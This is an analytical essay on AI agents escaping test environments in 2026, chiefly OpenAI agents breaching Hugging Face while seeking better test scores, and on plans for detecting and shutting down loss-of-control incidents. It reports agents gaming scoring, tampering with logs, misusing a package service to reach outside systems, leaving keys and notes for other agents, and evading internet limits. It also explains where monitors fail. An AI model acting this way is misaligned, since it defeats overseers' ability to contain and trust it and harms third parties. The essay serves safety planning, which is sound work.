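The public learned of these incidents almost in reverse order. The first Claude break-ins came in April, the Medicare access in June and the Hugging Face attack in July, but people heard about the Hugging Face attack first. Each incident was a precursor to the next, and the earlier ones showed that AI agents were getting into real systems during tests, but outsiders couldn't treat them as warnings because they didn't know about them.

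OpenAI had its own warning signs before the attack. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

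OpenAI had about two months of warning, and better monitoring would probably have been enough to use it. But OpenAI identified the signs after it knew the outcome, and it is hard to tell how many similar oddities in its research had led to nothing. Outsiders can't check this part of the account either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June. Still, companies rarely invent evidence of their own negligence, so the claim that there were signs is credible.

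### Were these warnings of something worse?

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Nothing suggests that they had been waiting for a chance to attack, so the incident is closer to Bostrom's story of the electrodes, in which a system finds an unwelcome way to achieve the goal it was given. The attempts to tamper with logs are more worrying, because an agent that hides its cheating from a scoring program might also hide it from people.

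Bostrom imagined a safety record that kept improving until a treacherous turn, but in 2026 some of the most capable models caused the most alarming incidents. This is partly good news, since it means dangerous behaviour can be visible before it is catastrophic. It doesn't rule out a treacherous turn later, because a system that successfully hid its intentions would cause no incidents until it was ready to act.

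Some people had doubted that early failures would persuade anyone. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* predicts that an early failure will look amateurish, "perhaps even adorable", because a system that fails to do real harm is by definition not very good at it. Many earlier laboratory cases fit that description, but an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents on a real company hardly does. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

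Christiano's worry about medium-sized failures suggests one way she could be right. If developers train their models until the visible misbehaviour stops, most of what remains will be hard to see. Similarly, most of the accidents that remain at very safe nuclear plants are bizarre ones. But a model could become more dangerous if training against visible cheating also teaches it to cheat less visibly.

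A warning also helps only if people correctly identify its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 with how AI companies handle failures. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to its probable source and redesign the cabin, whereas AI companies mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the problem becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The page also warns that people could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might argue that they needed to build smarter AI faster to defend against the next one.

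The comparison with NASA identifies a real weakness that METR, a research organisation that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, wants to address. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks outsiders should examine after such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then the developer may have moved on to a different model, since the best ARC-AGI-3 score doubled in the six weeks before September.

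OpenAI responded to the warning by announcing tighter limits on its research network, more monitoring of its agents' reasoning and a central team to handle incidents. It also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. These steps did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run, disclosed the incident within five days and paused other work with its most capable models.

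According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, the company then shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The company seems to have acted on a warning sign before the model harmed anyone outside, though in May it had seen signs of similar trouble and carried on.

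## What can be prepared for a sudden AI failure?

OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests revealed the trouble. A plan for a sudden failure has to work when the victims are the first to notice, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers have published several plans since 2025, which differ greatly in how much they rely on someone noticing the failure in time.

### Plans for losing control

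*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, looks for gaps in existing arrangements. It finds no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends shared criteria for detection, set rules for escalating an alarm, fast containment measures and regular exercises. Nearly all of these measures depend on a signal that something is wrong, and the report warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

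Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The July attack would probably count as a deviation.

Their practical advice concerns choices people make before switching a system on: where to use it, which tools and connections to give it, and what it may do with them. An agent that answers questions about a hospital's records, for instance, needs to read them but not to change them. If the database enforces that limit, the limit works much like passive protection, because the agent can't delete a record even when no one is watching.

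It is hard to foresee everything that a connection makes possible. OpenAI's test agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could use an internal service that fetched software packages. By 26 May, according to Willison, the agents had worked out how to make it fetch other things from outside. Stix and colleagues tell developers to consider every action that a tool could enable. This is good advice, but nobody can follow it completely. They also think society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, since even a system with the right goals can malfunction, so they want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

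*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) builds on China's existing emergency management system. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases.

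Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention and monitoring, which they compare to preferring fire-resistant buildings over fire escapes. They want China to require developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures that take effect once tests show a model has reached a set level of dangerous capability. Twelve companies worldwide had published such policies by December 2025, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to put such commitments into law.

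### Circuit breakers and escalation

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses what to do once an AI system is out of control. He mainly distinguishes cases by whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it.

An accidental loss of control can happen without any AI trying to escape. Many automated traders, for example, might react to each other so quickly that they drain a market before anyone can step in. Cutting the connection between them stops this, so a circuit breaker installed beforehand can do it automatically and allow a quick restart. Gruetzemacher wants these breakers to fail safe, meaning that a broken breaker disconnects the system instead of leaving it running.

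In an adversarial loss of control, the system adapts to whatever people try. Here he proposes escalation, borrowed from nuclear strategy. Officials authorise increasingly severe measures, with more senior people deciding on the harsher ones, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures for both kinds of incident into three classes by how much they disrupt:

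| Class | What the response disrupts | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Substantial parts of critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power |
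| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

A Class 2 shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable at that level because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

The split is useful because developers can install small circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, while preparing to cut off a country's power requires national-security authority. But somebody has to recognise which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how.

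The July attack would have been hard to classify as accidental or adversarial. The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score, not to escape human control, which makes it look accidental. But after OpenAI revoked the credentials they had obtained, deleted their messages to each other and fixed the flaw they had used on 4 July, they found another way to communicate within four days. A breaker that reset itself after an hour would have achieved little, so it seems safer to treat an incident as adversarial until someone shows that it isn't.

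Gruetzemacher also warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts people back where they started. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a small-scale case of this. On 19 July, agents running a different model came across keys and code that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have been enough while those keys and code remained.

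His framework leaves out detection and verification, though he says some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. This omission is large because a circuit breaker can't act before a sensor trips it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* partly fills this gap with warning indicators and a severity scale. It predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases, which would leave people time to respond. The July attack fell far short of a full loss of control, but it developed within hours.

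### Could OpenAI have stopped the July attack?

The dates in OpenAI's report are precise enough for a rough comparison of the required time with the available time.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's system on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several of its computer clusters. If we count the first command as the first warning OpenAI could have used, and administrator access as the point of no return, OpenAI had about 13 hours to respond.

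OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about eight days (192 hours) after the first command. Assume that staff then need 4 hours to work out what is happening, 1 hour to decide and 1 hour to shut the agents down. The required time is

192 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 198 hours

or about 15 times the time available. Noticing takes up 97 percent of it. Even if the other steps took no time at all, the response would come more than a week too late. With these assumptions, OpenAI would have needed an alert within 7 hours of the first command. The alert it did get wasn't even about Hugging Face, but about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems.

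If a developer noticed a failure quickly, the other steps would matter. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it began investigating, but took about a day to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face. It reported shutting down the family of models mainly responsible by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A developer that wants to stop a model within an hour needs an up-to-date list of everywhere the model is running.

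The result also depends on which cue we start from. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service and caused an outage. OpenAI's staff noticed the outage and fixed the flaw, but the tests evidently went on. Counting from the outage, OpenAI had about seven days before the break-in. Noticing took hardly any of that time, and the delay came from failing to see how serious the problem was. So the slow step was either noticing or diagnosis, depending on the cue, and a faster off switch would not have helped with either.

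OpenAI has since changed both. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because they don't have to finish the diagnosis before acting. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, the available time would have been at least 37 hours, and half an hour for diagnosis and decision would have been short enough. But OpenAI had already studied this attack in detail, so the claim is weak evidence about the next one.

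Monitors still seem to miss a lot, judging by Anthropic's figures. According to Axios, the company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 attacks simulated for the test. The monitor caught 8 of them every time and missed half every time. If each run had been an independent coin toss, only about one attack in 1,000 would have got past all ten. The runs evidently share the same blind spots, like identical reactor trips with the same faulty part. Running the monitor more often won't fix this, and even an instant shutdown could stop at most half of these attacks, because the monitor never noticed the rest.

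People couldn't check every action themselves. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, starting with the agents' route through other organisations' systems. That is one every 22 seconds on average. Fortune notes that most of the actions failed, so a reviewer would also have had to pick out the few that mattered.

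### Hazard analysis for an AI agent

STPA, a hazard analysis method built around commands and feedback, should reveal some of these weaknesses before an accident. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried it on an imaginary AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can edit code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis focuses on one loss, the theft of the company's secrets. Its control diagram includes the agent, the AI models that monitor it, a human auditor and the team that can shut everything down.

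Mylius lists four ways a shutdown command can go wrong. The team might fail to give it during a theft, give it when there is no theft, give it too late, or keep the agent off long after solving the problem. The command might come too late, for instance, because the alert goes to someone who is asleep or because a rule requires a manager's signature. A plan that covers only whether the off switch works would miss both of these problems.

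Another item on his list resembles a later incident. The imaginary company regularly wipes the agent's memory to stop it carrying knowledge from one task to the next. Mylius points out that the agent could save notes in the company's file storage and read them after the wipe. Eight months after he published this, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in the package service, where other agents found them. His example involved one agent writing to itself, and it is easy to find a match in a long list after the fact. Still, a developer who had taken that item seriously would have had a reason to check what agents were writing to shared storage.

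Mylius says that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. The work involved doesn't seem to be a good excuse for lacking one. In a trial he cites, two Google engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google estimates that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned ordinary software, but few safety measures take so little work.

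### What governments and companies have practised

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency kept the scenario secret, but an official said it explored "threats we are seeing now". That suggests the scenario involved hackers attacking AI companies or using AI, not an AI system that had escaped control.

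RAND runs exercises about later stages of AI development. Players act as the US government's most senior national security committee and recommend a response to an AI crisis. This gives them practice in making such decisions, though they may not hold those jobs when a crisis comes.

In October 2026 Axios reported that leading AI companies were rehearsing for a catastrophe. The scenarios centre on a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. Several industry insiders expected a major incident within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

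Much of this preparation seems to be political. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* says the planning centres on testing worst cases and preparing to brief Congress before it passes laws in anger. Executives reportedly think real regulation has little chance now, but want to influence the rules that would follow a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also lists educating Congress as an aim. Lawmakers may well need the help, since rules written in a panic can be bad. But briefing them after an accident would not prevent it, and the companies have an obvious interest in what Congress hears.

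Tabletop exercises can show that nobody knows who may order a shutdown. But like announced drills, they don't test whether anyone would notice the emergency, which took OpenAI eight days. A more useful drill would be to plant a harmless imitation of misbehaviour in a real training run, without telling the staff on duty, and time how long they take to stop the run. Anthropic tests its monitor in a similar way, with simulated attacks, and the same method could test the people who receive the alerts. A failed drill would waste a few hours of computing.

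### Reporting duties

Europe, California and New York now set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Rules | Incident | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Published July 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Published July 2025 |
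| California's Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act, which have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply. In California, developers have a longer deadline of 15 days to report critical safety incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

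The rules also require some preparation. Both state laws make large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California's law includes loss of control among the incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. Under the EU code, developers should define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might get there. These estimates give the authorities a chance to plan ahead.

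These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a 24-hour rule would have made little difference. The deadlines help most when a developer knows about an incident but hesitates to tell anyone. If a regulator hears within three days that agents have broken out of one company's tests, it can warn other companies to check theirs, but the early report only helps them if the regulator passes the warning on.

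### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model, and the developer can't switch that copy off or see what it is doing. People can also remove its safeguards. Somani and colleagues mention this as a problem for detection, but it is an even bigger problem for shutdown.

An AI model that copies itself still needs computers to run on, and running thousands of agents takes a lot of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that data centres could cut off customers whose machines show signs of a model copying itself. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, so that officials could stop them by not renewing it. Axios notes that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate, and that today's versions of the technology would need stronger protection against tampering. The proposal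 also would not affect chips already in use without the mechanism.

A better response is to protect whatever the model might attack, because a bank with good defences is safer from any model, whoever runs it. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about far more capable systems. He thinks people don't need to outsmart such a system if its targets are protected by physical or mathematical limits it can't get around. For example, a power station might have a shutdown switch that works only by hand.

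Downloadable models can help defenders too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI, and Schneier's excerpt names a downloadable model that helped the company decipher most of the attackers' hidden commands. The objection is right that shutdown plans offer little protection against these models, but that doesn't mean nothing else can be prepared.

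### Shutdowns that do harm

The more hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI, the more harm a shutdown does. Suppose that closing a group of data centres for a day costs $500 million and would prevent $50 billion of damage if an alarm is real. The closure is worth it if the chance of a real emergency is above 1 percent. If customers' working backups reduce the cost of the closure to $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. Officials can then act on weaker evidence, which usually means acting sooner.

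Gruetzemacher wants governments to make food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, partly so that leaders will be willing to shut down AI when necessary. The hospital that tracked patients with pre-printed armbands and the Romanian controllers who went back to paper strips had this kind of backup. But people have to keep practising the skills these backups depend on. A hospital that lets AI read every scan for ten years may have no one left who can read them during a shutdown.

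Gruetzemacher also suggests that each class of measure is justified once an incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. This works for a slow incident, but in a fast one, officials who wait for $500 million of damage before closing the data centres may be too late to prevent the rest. It would be better to compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage still to come, even though nobody can measure that damage yet.

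Automatic stops can also misfire. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, or ten a day. If each false alarm pauses only the flagged task for half an hour, the developer loses five hours of work a day and would hardly notice. But customers would leave if every false alarm stopped the whole service, and staff would soon disconnect the monitor.

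An automatic stop should at first halt only a small part of a system. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. But stopping one of 1,200 agents that share a message board would leave the rest running, so the stop should widen quickly if several alarms come from agents that can reach each other. A single off switch for all AI chips is much harder to justify, because one faulty command or stolen key could turn them all off, much as a single CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers.
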